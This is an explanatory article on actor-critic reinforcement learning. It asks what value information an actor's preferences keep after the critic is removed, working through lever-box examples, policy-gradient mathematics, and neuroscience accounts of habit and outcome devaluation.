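# Where cached value resides in actor-critic agents deployed without their critics

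## Actors, critics and two accounts of habit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards instead of worked examples. Actor-critic methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, train an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. Engineers use these methods to train robot controllers and game-playing programs. Neuroscientists have also used them as a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help animals select actions.

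After training, developers usually drop the critic and run the actor alone. The critic's estimates strongly shaped the actor's behaviour, but they are no longer in use. Psychologists have argued for decades about a case that looks similar, a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. On one theory, a stored estimate of reward drives the rat's habit. On another, the rat presses because it has pressed many times before, without using any estimate of reward. Whether either theory fits an actor without its critic depends on what the actor has kept from training.

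### Reward, value and advantage

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) formalises a standard experiment on rats, using a box with a lever and a food tray. The agent in the box could be a rat or a program. Each trial starts with the tray empty. If the agent presses the lever, a pellet drops into the tray, and if it then walks to the tray, it gets the pellet. Any other order (going to the tray first, or pressing again while the pellet is in the tray) ends the trial without food.

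Reward is a number the agent receives after each action, here 1 for the pellet and 0 for everything else. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose the agent's current policy is to press half the time at the start of a trial and to walk to the tray 80% of the time when a pellet is waiting.

The state value, V(s), is the total future reward expected from a situation under the current policy. When a pellet is waiting, V(s) is 0.8 because the agent collects the pellet 80% of the time. At the start, V(s) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The action value, Q(s,a), is the total future reward expected after taking a given action in a situation. The advantage, A(s,a), is Q(s,a) minus V(s), or how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation.

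| Situation | V(s) | Action | Probability | Q(s,a) | A(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | Press lever | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| Start | 0.4 | Go to tray | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Pellet waiting | 0.8 | Go to tray | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Pellet waiting | 0.8 | Press again | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

These numbers describe the policy as much as the box. If the agent became clumsier at collecting pellets, V at the start would fall although the lever worked as well as ever. And an action that the policy always takes has an advantage of exactly zero, since the average it has to beat is its own. An agent that performed the task perfectly would have a state value of 1 at the start and an advantage of 0 for the press. (Most algorithms also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the lever box γ is 1, to keep the arithmetic plain.)

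### One training step

An actor-critic agent has to estimate the numbers in the table from experience. Jensen (2023) derives the standard algorithm in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, and the lever box can illustrate one step of it. Suppose that early in training the critic's estimates are 0.3 for the start and 0.6 for the pellet waiting, both too low. The actor stores a number for each action, called the action preference or logit. The softmax function turns these preferences into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each preference and dividing each result by the total. At the start of the trial both preferences are 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5.

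The agent presses the lever. No reward comes, but the pellet drops into the tray. The prediction error is the difference between the reward that the critic expected and what it then observes or newly expects:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = 0 + 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic now raises its estimate for the start from 0.3 to 0.33, a small step towards the new figure. The actor uses the same prediction error, δ, to make the action just taken more probable in proportion to δ, or less probable when δ is negative. With an actor learning rate of 1, the preference for pressing rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15 and the preference for the tray falls by the same amount. The probability of pressing goes from 50% to about 57%.

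The agent received no pellet during this step, so the press became more probable only because the critic's estimate was higher for the next situation than for the present one. If the agent then walks to the tray and gets the pellet, the second prediction error is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the critic's estimate for the waiting pellet rises to 0.64. The next press will then bring a slightly larger prediction error than the first (0.64 − 0.33 = 0.31). Over many trials, the prediction error moves back from the reward to the events that precede it. Jensen reproduces this pattern in a small simulated grid, and recordings from dopamine neurons show a similar pattern. Once the critic's estimates are accurate, pressing gives a prediction error of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is the advantage in the table, so the actor has in effect been training on samples of the advantage.

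Practical systems usually combine several consecutive prediction errors. *Learning When to Think* (Salla and Stepputtis, 2026) works through a two-step case where the rewards are 0.1 and 0.7, the critic's estimates for the two situations are 0.2 and 0.3, and γ is 0.9. The prediction errors are 0.17 and 0.4. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, multiplies the second error by 0.9 × 0.8 and adds it to the first, giving an estimated advantage of 0.458 for the first action. The actor trains on that figure, and the critic trains towards 0.2 + 0.458 = 0.658. This target differs from the discounted reward the agent actually collected, 0.73, because it partly depends on the critic's own earlier estimates.

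An actor can learn without a critic, as in REINFORCE, an older algorithm that scales each update by the reward that followed. Subtracting V(s) from that reward leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. Replacing the later rewards with the critic's estimate reduces the noise further, but Jensen points out that an inaccurate critic then biases the actor. The policy can therefore keep errors it learned from the critic after the critic is removed.

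### Choosing without the critic

In the step above, the critic supplied only δ. The agent chose its action by computing two preferences from the situation and sampling from the resulting probabilities. Once the policy is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, the agent no longer uses δ, so deleting the critic does not change its behavior.

Salla and Stepputtis prove this for their own agent, a network that refines its representation of a situation up to eight times before it acts. They replace only the critic's outputs with arbitrary functions. The probabilities of the first action stay the same, so the probabilities of the next situation do too, and the same holds at every later step. The expected reward is therefore unchanged. The proof covers only a frozen policy. Changing what the critic learns to predict during training would change the representation that the actor uses.

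Not every learning agent can keep acting without its value estimates. A Q-learning agent stores an estimate of Q for each action and picks the action with the largest estimate, so without these estimates it has no basis for choosing.

The critic takes up computation and contributes nothing to the choice of action, so developers have an easy reason to drop it. *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* (Yang, Mishani and colleagues, 2025) describes running the actor alone as standard practice and as a waste of what the critic has learned. The paper's method instead uses the critic to rank candidate movements of a robot arm in a search through possible futures. This takes a lot of computation because the search runs both networks repeatedly, often with a physics simulation for each movement it tries. Yang and colleagues spread the work over many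 processor threads to make it fast enough.

In robotics, the critic often can't be deployed because it needs inputs that exist only in simulation. The walking robot in *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026) has an actor that takes only signals available on the real machine and a critic that takes privileged inputs for training. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) showed in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that a critic can use any such extra signal without biasing the actor's updates, provided the signal depends on the state of the environment.

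A critic can greatly affect how an actor performs after the critic is removed. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) trained a simulated floating robot to reach a target while up to four of its eight thrusters failed. The critic received the true condition of every thruster, which the actor never received. With four thrusters faulty, an actor with a small recurrent memory succeeded in 70.2% of episodes. An actor of the same design, trained on the same failures but with a critic that lacked the fault data, succeeded in 4.0%. No critic ran in these tests, so the difference must lie in the actors' weights.

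This does not show that the actor had copied the critic's estimates. An actor with no memory still reached 66.4% when it had trained with the informed critic. The critic's estimates depended on which thrusters had failed, which an actor cannot tell from a single observation of position and speed. That actor had kept a way of steering that works across many faults, presumably without any estimate of how well a given episode was likely to go.

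### The devaluation experiment

Psychologists' standard test of whether an animal acts with an outcome in view is outcome devaluation. They make an outcome worthless after training, then test whether the animal continues the action that used to earn it. *Investigating habits* traces the logic of this three-stage procedure to an early experiment by Adams.

Experimenters first train hungry rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they devalue the food, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by following the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rats ill and puts them off the food. Finally, they return the rats to the lever and count presses in an extinction test, in which no food arrives. If food did arrive, the rats could learn during the test that pressing now leads to food they no longer want, and the count would mix old knowledge with new. *Actions,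 Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains that the missing food itself discourages pressing, so experimenters compare these rats with others that go through the same extinction test without the devaluation.

A rat under goal-directed control presses the lever because it wants the pellet that pressing produces, so after devaluation it should press less from the start of the test. Under habitual control, a rat presses because the lever is there. Drummond and Niv explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that devaluation should not change this rat's behavior, because the devaluation stage involved neither the lever nor the act of pressing and so left the link between them intact.

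Rats show both patterns. After brief training, say four daily sessions, devaluing the food sharply reduces lever pressing. After about fifteen sessions, rats tend to keep pressing for food they no longer want. Both patterns can appear in one animal within seconds of each other. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were no longer hungry, they still pressed the lever but rarely pulled the chain. "Habitual" therefore describes an action under certain conditions rather than a whole animal.

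### Two accounts of the habit

In the cached-value account that Daw and colleagues set out in 2005, habits are choices driven by cached values. A cached value is a stored summary of long-run reward, kept without a record of which outcome produced it. In the lever box, pressing might have a cached value of 0.8 whether the tray gave pellets or sugar water. Making the pellets disgusting doesn't change that value until the rat presses again, gets a pellet and registers a prediction error. Drummond and Niv explain that the rat can't correct the value by reasoning either, because it has stored only the total and not the parts. In goal-directed control, the animal searches a learned model of the task, from action to outcome, and uses the outcome's current value. Search makes good use of limited experience, but its errors accumulate with each step it looks ahead, while a cached value is quick to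 look up but takes long training to become reliable. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain follows whichever estimate is less uncertain at the moment, which would explain why long training turns an action into a habit.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, returned to an older, value-free account in which habits are links from situation to action, strengthened by repetition whatever the outcome. Reward affects habits only indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system keeps choosing rewarded actions and the habit system picks up whatever the animal keeps doing. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, simulate a task in which action A is rewarded half the time and action B never, until the odds swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon favours B, but the habit system goes on favouring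 A long after the swap, until the agent has been choosing B consistently. Miller and colleagues class both caching and search as goal-directed, since both use expected reward. Some evidence from people has since supported the value-free account. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that the more often participants had made a choice in training, the stronger the habit at test, and that this habit strength had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

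### Where value could remain

Both accounts predict that the overtrained rat will keep pressing in the extinction test. They differ on what the rat has stored, and an actor without its critic fits neither account fully. It uses no estimate of reward when it chooses, which matches the value-free account of habit, but it was formed by prediction errors rather than repetition. In the training step above, the press became more probable because the prediction error was positive, and a negative error would have made the same press less probable. Daw and colleagues, in their chapter on the basal ganglia, describe the arrangement as cached values used to train a cached policy, with only the policy determining decisions. In the version they model, the policy's stored numbers are advantages, so the actor does hold something very close to value, whereas most actors in current use store preferences.

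Training therefore uses values to adjust the actor, but the actor selects actions without them. Any trace of those values that remains could be in the deleted critic, the action preferences, the features in a shared trunk, or the activations that the network computes while it runs.

Some of the critic's knowledge may never reach the policy, in which case deleting the critic destroys it. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports a test with a fixed policy. At each step the policy proposed four actions, the experimenters tried each one in a copy of the environment, and the critic scored the resulting situations. Acting on these scores succeeded in 70.4% of attempts, against 56.9% for a majority vote among the four proposals. Checking only whether a proposal immediately finished the task gave 59.5%, so the copied environment accounts for a little of the gain.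 The rest came from the critic's scores for unfinished situations, which the policy was not exploiting on its own. The scores were still rough, because when they differed between two proposals, they ranked the pair correctly only 57% of the time, or 71% for the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps.

Action preferences are the most obvious candidate, because every prediction error changes them. One step in the lever box moved them by 0.15 each way, and a trained actor's preferences are the accumulated result of many such steps. Whether they still measure value, or only favour some actions over others, depends on the algorithm.

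Some agents, such as *CHEHAB RL* (2026), which speeds up computations on encrypted data, keep the actor and critic in separate networks. Deleting its critic removes every layer trained directly to predict reward. In other agents, the actor and critic share a trunk of network layers that feeds separate output heads. The agent in *MechRL* (2026), which looks for the working parts of other neural networks, has three heads for choosing an action and one for estimating value. Removing the value head leaves the trunk, including features that value training may have helped form. Such features can affect behaviour. On a cube-stacking task with rare events, Salla and Stepputtis traced most of their agent's gain over a fixed-depth version to value training, although the agent does not use its value outputs when it acts.

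The fourth place, which has no counterpart in the lever box, is the activity that a recurrent network carries from one moment to the next, allowing it to adapt as it goes. Jensen, reproducing work by Wang and colleagues, used an actor-critic method to train such a network to choose between two levers, each with its own probability of giving a reward. The probabilities were new in every episode, and the network received its previous action and reward as input. Within each episode, it tried out the levers and settled on the better one, taking longer when the two were nearly equal. Its internal activity moved to different regions depending on the first lever's reward probability. This does not prove that the activity contains an estimate of value that drives the choice, since activity could track the reward probabilities for other reasons. But the network adapted to each new pair of levers while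 its weights stayed fixed, and it did not receive the critic's output as input.

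## What the mathematics says an actor's preferences store

How much an actor's preferences reveal about reward depends on the rule that used prediction errors to update them. Most of the theory concerns three rules: plain policy gradient, natural policy gradient, and training with a bonus for random behaviour. The cleanest results assume that the actor keeps a separate preference for every action in every situation, as in a table, and that the critic makes no errors. Large neural networks satisfy neither assumption, so these results describe an ideal case.

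A task with two levers makes the rules easy to compare. The left lever always gives a reward of 1.0 and the right lever always gives 0.6. The trial ends after one pull, so Q for each lever equals its reward. The agent starts with both preferences at 0.

### Plain policy gradient

Plain policy gradient moves each preference in the direction that increases expected reward. Write θ(s,a) for the preference for action *a* in situation *s*, and π(a|s) for the probability of that action. Because of the softmax, raising θ(s,a) slightly raises the action's own probability at the rate π(a|s)(1 − π(a|s)). It lowers the probability of each other action *b* at the rate π(a|s)π(b|s). Multiplying each of these changes by the Q of the action concerned and adding them up gives the effect on expected reward in that situation:

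$$\pi(a|s)\Big[Q(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b|s)\,Q(s,b)\Big] = \pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)$$

The sum inside the bracket is the policy's average, V(s), so the bracket is the advantage. A preference also matters more in a situation that the agent often meets. The full result, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, state and prove, is:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta(s,a)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; \pi(a|s)\; A(s,a)$$

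The left side is the rate at which the agent's expected total reward rises with the preference. On the right, d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in situation *s*, with later visits counting for less, and 1/(1 − γ) turns that share into a discounted number of visits. Here Q is expected future reward with nothing added. Each update changes the preference by the left side times a learning rate, η.

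An agent that learns from sampled actions follows the formula only on average. In *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026), a sampled action's preference changes by ηA(1 − π), and every other action's preference changes in the opposite direction by ηA times that action's probability. With the prediction error as A, this update moved the lever-box preferences by 0.15 each way. Researchers who train language models use the same rule, with words or parts of words as the actions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) restates it as a change of ηπA.

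The formula is undefined in the lever box, where γ is 1 and 1/(1 − γ) divides by zero. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, point out that most of the theory does not cover this case, although much reinforcement learning on language models sets γ to 1. They replace d(s)/(1 − γ) with the expected number of visits to each situation that the agent eventually leaves for good. Under the policy described earlier, the agent visits the start once per trial and encounters a waiting pellet in half of all trials.

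| Situation | Action | Visits per trial | Probability | Advantage | Change in preference (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Press lever | 1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| Start | Go to tray | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 |
| Pellet waiting | Go to tray | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.08 |
| Pellet waiting | Press again | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.08 |

Pressing again while a pellet waits is the worst mistake the agent can make in the box, twice as bad as going to the empty tray. Yet the preference for pressing again falls less than half as much as the preference for going to the empty tray, because the agent seldom gets the chance to make this mistake and seldom makes it when it can. The size of a preference therefore depends on how often the agent reached the state and chose the action during training, as well as on the action's advantage.

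The same dependence on probability can make the preferences rank actions wrongly for a long time. Mei and colleagues ran the exact update on three actions that paid 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from a policy that chose them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. The average reward under that policy is 0.149, so the best action has an advantage of 0.851 and the second best 0.751. Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives a gradient of 0.009 for the best action and 0.038 for the second best. The policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. When the two rare actions swapped starting probabilities, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. Mei and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient eventually finds the best policy, but an actor frozen while the policy was stuck would hold a higher preference for the action worth 0.9 than for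 the action worth 1.0.

With the two levers and equal starting probabilities, the ranking is right from the first update. The size of the gap between the preferences is still hard to interpret, because it depends on the number of updates as well as the difference in reward. With a learning rate of 1, the gap is 1.64 after 10 updates. If the rewards had been 1.0 and 0.96, a tenth as far apart, the gap would have been 1.61 after 100 updates. The growth also slows as the better lever becomes more probable, because the update contains π. In the original task, the gap passes 2 after 14 updates but reaches 4 only after about 77.

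### Natural policy gradient

Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, and not by how much it changes the preferences. A matrix called the Fisher information matrix does the conversion. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that for a table of preferences the result is remarkably simple:

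$$\theta_{t+1}(s,a) = \theta_t(s,a) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,A_t(s,a)$$

Here *t* counts updates and A_t is the advantage under the policy at that moment, again with the ordinary Q. Neither d(s) nor π(a|s) appears, because the natural step solves a weighted fitting problem. It finds numbers w(s,a) that, after subtracting their average under the policy, come as close as possible to the advantages, with frequent situations and actions counting for more. The advantages themselves fit perfectly, since their average under the policy is zero. They fit perfectly under any weighting, so the weights d(s) and π(a|s) drop out.

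Repeating the update gives a running sum:

$$\theta_T(s,a) = \theta_0(s,a) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_t(s,a)$$

With γ = 0 and η = 1, the two levers' advantages differ by 0.4 whatever the current policy, so the gap between their preferences grows by 0.4 per update. After 10 updates the gap is 4, and the agent pulls the better lever 98% of the time. If the payments differed by only 0.04, the gap would take 100 updates to reach 4. Someone who examined only the frozen preferences couldn't tell whether the gap came from a large difference in value or from a small one with longer training.

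In this task, someone with the training log could recover 0.4 by dividing by the number of updates, but only because the levers give the same reward however well the agent behaves. In the lever box, however, pressing is worth more to an agent that is better at collecting pellets. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, use a version of the rule without γ for tasks with a fixed number of decisions. Each update multiplies an action's probability by exp(ηQ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

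Suppose the lever-box agent starts with every preference at 0 and makes three such updates with η = 1. At the time of each update, it collects 50%, 73% and 88% of waiting pellets. The Q for pressing at the start takes the same values, so the preference gap there grows by 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, reaching 2.11. Dividing the gap by three gives 0.70, the average value of pressing under the earlier, less successful policies. After the third update, the agent collects 95% of waiting pellets, and pressing is worth 0.95.

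Barua and Khodadadian write their rule with Q where Agarwal and colleagues write the advantage. The two versions produce the same behaviour, since V(s) is equal for all actions in a situation and the rescaling removes it. They can leave different numbers in storage, however. Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a variant that adds Q directly to the preferences. After 10 updates on the two levers, this variant would store 10 and 6, whereas the advantage version would store 0.77 and −3.23. Both pairs have a gap of 4. From 10 and 6, a person who knew the number of updates could recover both payments. The pair 0.77 and −3.23 gives back only their difference. (The extra information in the first pair has no influence on what the agent does.)

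Natural policy gradient matters beyond theory because popular algorithms resemble it. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used methods, as a generalisation of it. Both improve the policy while keeping it near its previous version. Barua and Khodadadian note that the exact natural update maximises expected Q minus a penalty for distance from the old policy. Each policy is built on the one before, so old advantages accumulate in the preferences.

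### Training with an entropy bonus

Under both plain and natural policy gradient, the gap between the two levers never stops growing. The best policy always pulls the left lever, and a softmax reaches certainty only with an infinite gap. Developers often prevent this by rewarding randomness. Entropy, H(s), is the usual measure:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

It is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. A number α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. (Many papers call it τ, or the temperature.)

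With this bonus, the two-lever agent maximises its average payment plus αH. At the best policy, r(a) − α log π(a) is the same for both levers, where r(a) is what lever a pays. If it were higher for one lever, shifting a little probability to that lever would increase the total. If *c* is the shared value, then log π(a) = (r(a) − c)/α. A softmax preference equals the log-probability plus a constant, so each preference is r(a)/α plus a constant.

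O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Policy Gradient and Q-Learning*, derive the general version. When training with the bonus has reached a point where the updates average to zero, a table of preferences satisfies:

$$\theta(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha} + \text{a constant for each situation}$$

With α = 0.2, the preference gap between the two levers is 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the agent pulls the better lever 88% of the time. This gap no longer depends on the number of updates.

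Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, show why only one policy can be best in a one-step task. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by α times its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the best one. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero only when they are identical. For example, an agent that pulled both levers equally often would score 0.94 including the bonus, against 1.03 for the 88% policy. Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence*, prove the same result more briefly and extend it to tasks with many steps. They show that each round of recalculating the values reduces the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size, so there can be only one solution.

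Cen and colleagues analyse natural policy gradient with the bonus, and their update shows how a running sum turns into a fixed quantity. Apart from a constant for each situation, it is:

$$\theta_{t+1}(s,a) = \Big(1 - \frac{\eta\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big)\,\theta_t(s,a) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,Q_t(s,a)$$

The update shrinks the old preferences before adding to them. For the two levers with η = 1 and α = 0.2, each update keeps 80% of the existing gap and adds 0.4. The gap goes from 0.4 to 0.72 to 0.98 and approaches 2, where the 20% lost in each update equals the 0.4 added. Contributions from early, poor policies fade in the same way.

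| Training rule (η = 1) | Gap when payments differ by 0.4, after 10 updates | Gap when payments differ by 0.04, after 100 updates | Gap when payments differ by 0.4 and training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1.64 | 1.61 | Grows without limit |
| Natural policy gradient | 4.00 | 4.00 | Grows without limit |
| Natural policy gradient with entropy bonus, α = 0.2 | 1.79 | 0.20 | Settles at 2.00 |

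### Which Q the preferences contain

Researchers who state the entropy result define Q differently. O'Donoghue and colleagues use the ordinary Q. Their bonus acts on the update in the present situation and never enters the expected reward. Cen and colleagues, and Mei and colleagues in their analysis of entropy, add the bonus to the reward itself, so their Q includes the bonuses the agent will earn for later random choices. Schulman and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and their Q includes the later penalties but not the one for the present choice. *Advantage Matching* is a recent example of this general form, which reduces to an entropy bonus when the reference policy gives all actions equal probability.

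These definitions agree for the two levers, where nothing follows the first choice. They disagree in the lever box. Take a large bonus, α = 1, with no discounting. When a pellet is waiting, the gap between going to the tray and pressing again settles at 1, and the agent collects the pellet 73% of the time. At the start, going to the tray ends the trial with nothing, so the preference gap there equals the Q for pressing:

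- With the ordinary Q of O'Donoghue and colleagues, it is 0.73, the true chance of getting the pellet.
- With the entropy bonus inside Q, as Mei and colleagues define it, it is 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31.
- With the penalty that Schulman and colleagues use, measured from a policy that treats both actions equally, it is 0.73 − 0.11 = 0.62.

A trial can deliver only one pellet, worth 1, so 1.31 cannot be a forecast of food alone. It also includes credit for the random choice the agent will make at the next step. With α = 0.2, the three Q values are closer together, at 0.99, 1.00 and 0.86.

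### Reading values back from a frozen actor

O'Donoghue and colleagues turn their result around to estimate Q from the policy:

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\big[\log \pi(a|s) + H(s)\big] + V(s)$$

For the two levers at α = 0.2, the log-probabilities are −0.127 and −2.127, and the entropy is 0.365. The first term on the right is therefore +0.048 for the left lever and −0.352 for the right. These are the correct advantages, and they differ by 0.4. Recovering the payments of 1.0 and 0.6 requires adding V(s), which is 0.952. The actor's probabilities do not contain that number, which the critic estimated and which was lost when the critic was deleted.

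An agent trained in two rooms, one with levers that give rewards of 10.0 and 9.6 and the other with levers that give 1.0 and 0.6, would behave identically in both. This holds for any training rule, because adding the same amount to every preference in a situation leaves a softmax unchanged. The policy's probabilities therefore cannot be used to compare values from different situations.

Like a cached value, the preferences also do not record which outcome followed an action, and that information cannot be recovered even from the raw stored numbers. Reward enters each of these formulas as a single number, so pellets and sugar water of equal worth would leave the same preferences. A lever that gave a reward of 2.0 half the time would, on average, leave the same preference as one that always gave 1.0. If pellets later became worthless, nothing in the preferences would show which action had produced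 them.

An actor's preferences can preserve the difference in value between actions in one situation. Recovering that difference requires knowing α and which kind of Q the algorithm used, and training must have continued long enough for the preferences to settle. Applying the formula doesn't test whether these conditions hold. It returns numbers for any policy that gives every action some chance, even one that never trained on reward, because any such policy can be written as a softmax of some set of numbers.

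Errors the actor learned from the critic also carry over into these numbers. If the critic had estimated the right lever's reward at 0.8 throughout training, the gap would have settled at 1, and the formula would give a difference of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Cen and colleagues prove that this damage is limited, because training behaves as it would with a perfect critic until it reaches a floor proportional to the largest error in the critic's estimates.

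### Small bonuses and unfinished training

A small entropy bonus makes the settled preferences hard to reach and hard to measure from the agent's actions. With α = 0.01, the gap for the two levers should settle at 40, and the agent would then pull the worse lever about once in 10¹⁷ trials. Nobody could estimate that probability by watching the agent, although one could still calculate it from the stored preferences. Cen and colleagues show that the number of updates needed to reach them grows in proportion to 1/(ηα), so cutting α from 0.2 to 0.01 means roughly twenty times as many updates.

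An actor frozen early would give a misleading answer. After 10 natural-gradient updates with α = 0.01, the gap is 3.8, almost the same as the 4.0 with no bonus. The formula for settled preferences would then give a difference of 0.038, less than a tenth of the true one. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a small penalty as the usual case, so this problem probably affects many real agents.

Plain policy gradient converges even more slowly. For one-step tasks, Mei and colleagues prove that each update shrinks the remaining error by at least a fraction equal to ηα times the smallest action probability. For the two levers with α = 0.2 and η = 1, this guarantees a reduction of at least 2.4% per update, whereas the natural version removes 20%. When an action has become extremely rare, the guaranteed reduction is close to zero. Preferences for actions the agent has nearly stopped taking are therefore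 the least likely to have reached their proper values.

### Clipping

PPO reuses each batch of experience for several updates, but it stops pushing an action's probability up or down once that probability has moved too far from where it was when the agent collected the batch. A common limit is 20% in either direction. If the two-lever agent starts with equal probabilities, it reaches the limits at 60% and 40%, a gap of 0.41. With small steps and enough updates per batch, this limit sets the gap instead of the value difference, so rewards that differed by 0.4 and rewards that differed by 4.0 would both leave the gap near 0.41 after the first batch.

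Over many batches, the effect of clipping depends on which limit the updates hit more often. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses clipping under natural policy gradient and finds that the limit on decreases in an action's probability makes the policy more random, while the limit on increases makes it less random. Two actors trained on identical rewards could therefore end up with different preference gaps because their developers chose different limits.

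### Actors that are networks

A neural network computes its preferences for all actions and situations from shared weights, so a change made for one situation alters the preferences in others. Suppose an agent meets two rooms that its network cannot distinguish. In one, which it visits three-quarters of the time, two levers give rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. In the other, both levers give the same reward. With α = 0.2, the shared gap between the levers' preferences settles at 1.5. Multiplying that gap by α gives a reward difference of 0.3, but the true differences are 0.4 and 0. The result depends on how often the agent visited each room, unlike the entropy result for tables.

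O'Donoghue and colleagues say that the exact relation between preferences and Q is unlikely to hold in a network. The preferences are instead a best fit, with an error that no small change in the weights can reduce. Agarwal and colleagues find something similar for natural policy gradient, where each update adds the closest approximation to the advantages that the network can express. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves that the simplest such actors, whose preferences are weighted sums of fixed features, converge quickly with an entropy bonus, but only up to an error that depends on how well those features can represent the values.

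The approximation can still be good enough to use. O'Donoghue and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates Q from a network's preferences and then improves those estimates by Q-learning. On the full suite of Atari games, it outperformed both a standard actor-critic method and Q-learning. This is limited evidence about ordinary actors, because the algorithm kept its estimate of V and used extra updates, which ordinary actors don't receive, that pushed the preferences towards Q.

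These training rules can be checked more directly in language models, where several groups have used them to predict how a model's entropy, or randomness, changes. Advantages should first determine how the preferences change, by πA for plain policy gradient or by A for natural policy gradient. Those changes should then determine how entropy changes, with entropy falling when preferences rise mainly for words that were already likely.

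*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the two steps together and found only weak correlations between the predicted and actual changes in entropy. It attributes this to the theory assuming the simplest form of gradient descent, when real training uses a different optimiser. Shared weights are another possible cause. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) has to assume an independent preference for every word in every context to derive its own prediction, but acknowledges that a real model's entangled parameters shape all of these preferences.

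Yu, Li and Wu (2026) had much more success in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, correctly predicting the direction of the change in 95.5% of the intervals between saved versions of their models, excluding collapsed training runs. But they started from measured changes in the preferences, so their result supports only the second step. The first step, from advantages to preferences, is probably the weak one, and anyone who tries to read values out of a trained network's preferences has to rely on it.

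## Is a policy trained on values itself value-free?

An actor's preferences can preserve some differences in value, although the actor uses no estimate of reward when it chooses. Researchers who study how brains make choices disagree about whether to call such a learner "value-free". Much of their argument is about what policy-gradient and actor-critic algorithms store and use, so it applies to artificial agents too.

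*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) argues that brains may make most choices without computing values. It suggests that animals learn policies directly, and the actor-critic method is one of its main examples. *Value-free reinforcement learning* (Bennett, Niv and Langdon, 2021) argues that policy-gradient models explain some findings about behaviour and the brain more simply than models that compare learned values. It describes these models as improving a policy without first learning values. That description fits REINFORCE better than it fits an actor-critic method, whose critic does learn values, so the case for calling an actor-critic agent value-free has to rest on the actor.

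### Reading values from action tendencies

Hayden and Niv argue that an actor's action tendencies can't be read as action values. They imagine four actions that give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent does as well as possible by always taking the third action or always taking the fourth. After training, the actor's stored weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. Weights from earlier in training, say 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2, would be almost as misleading.

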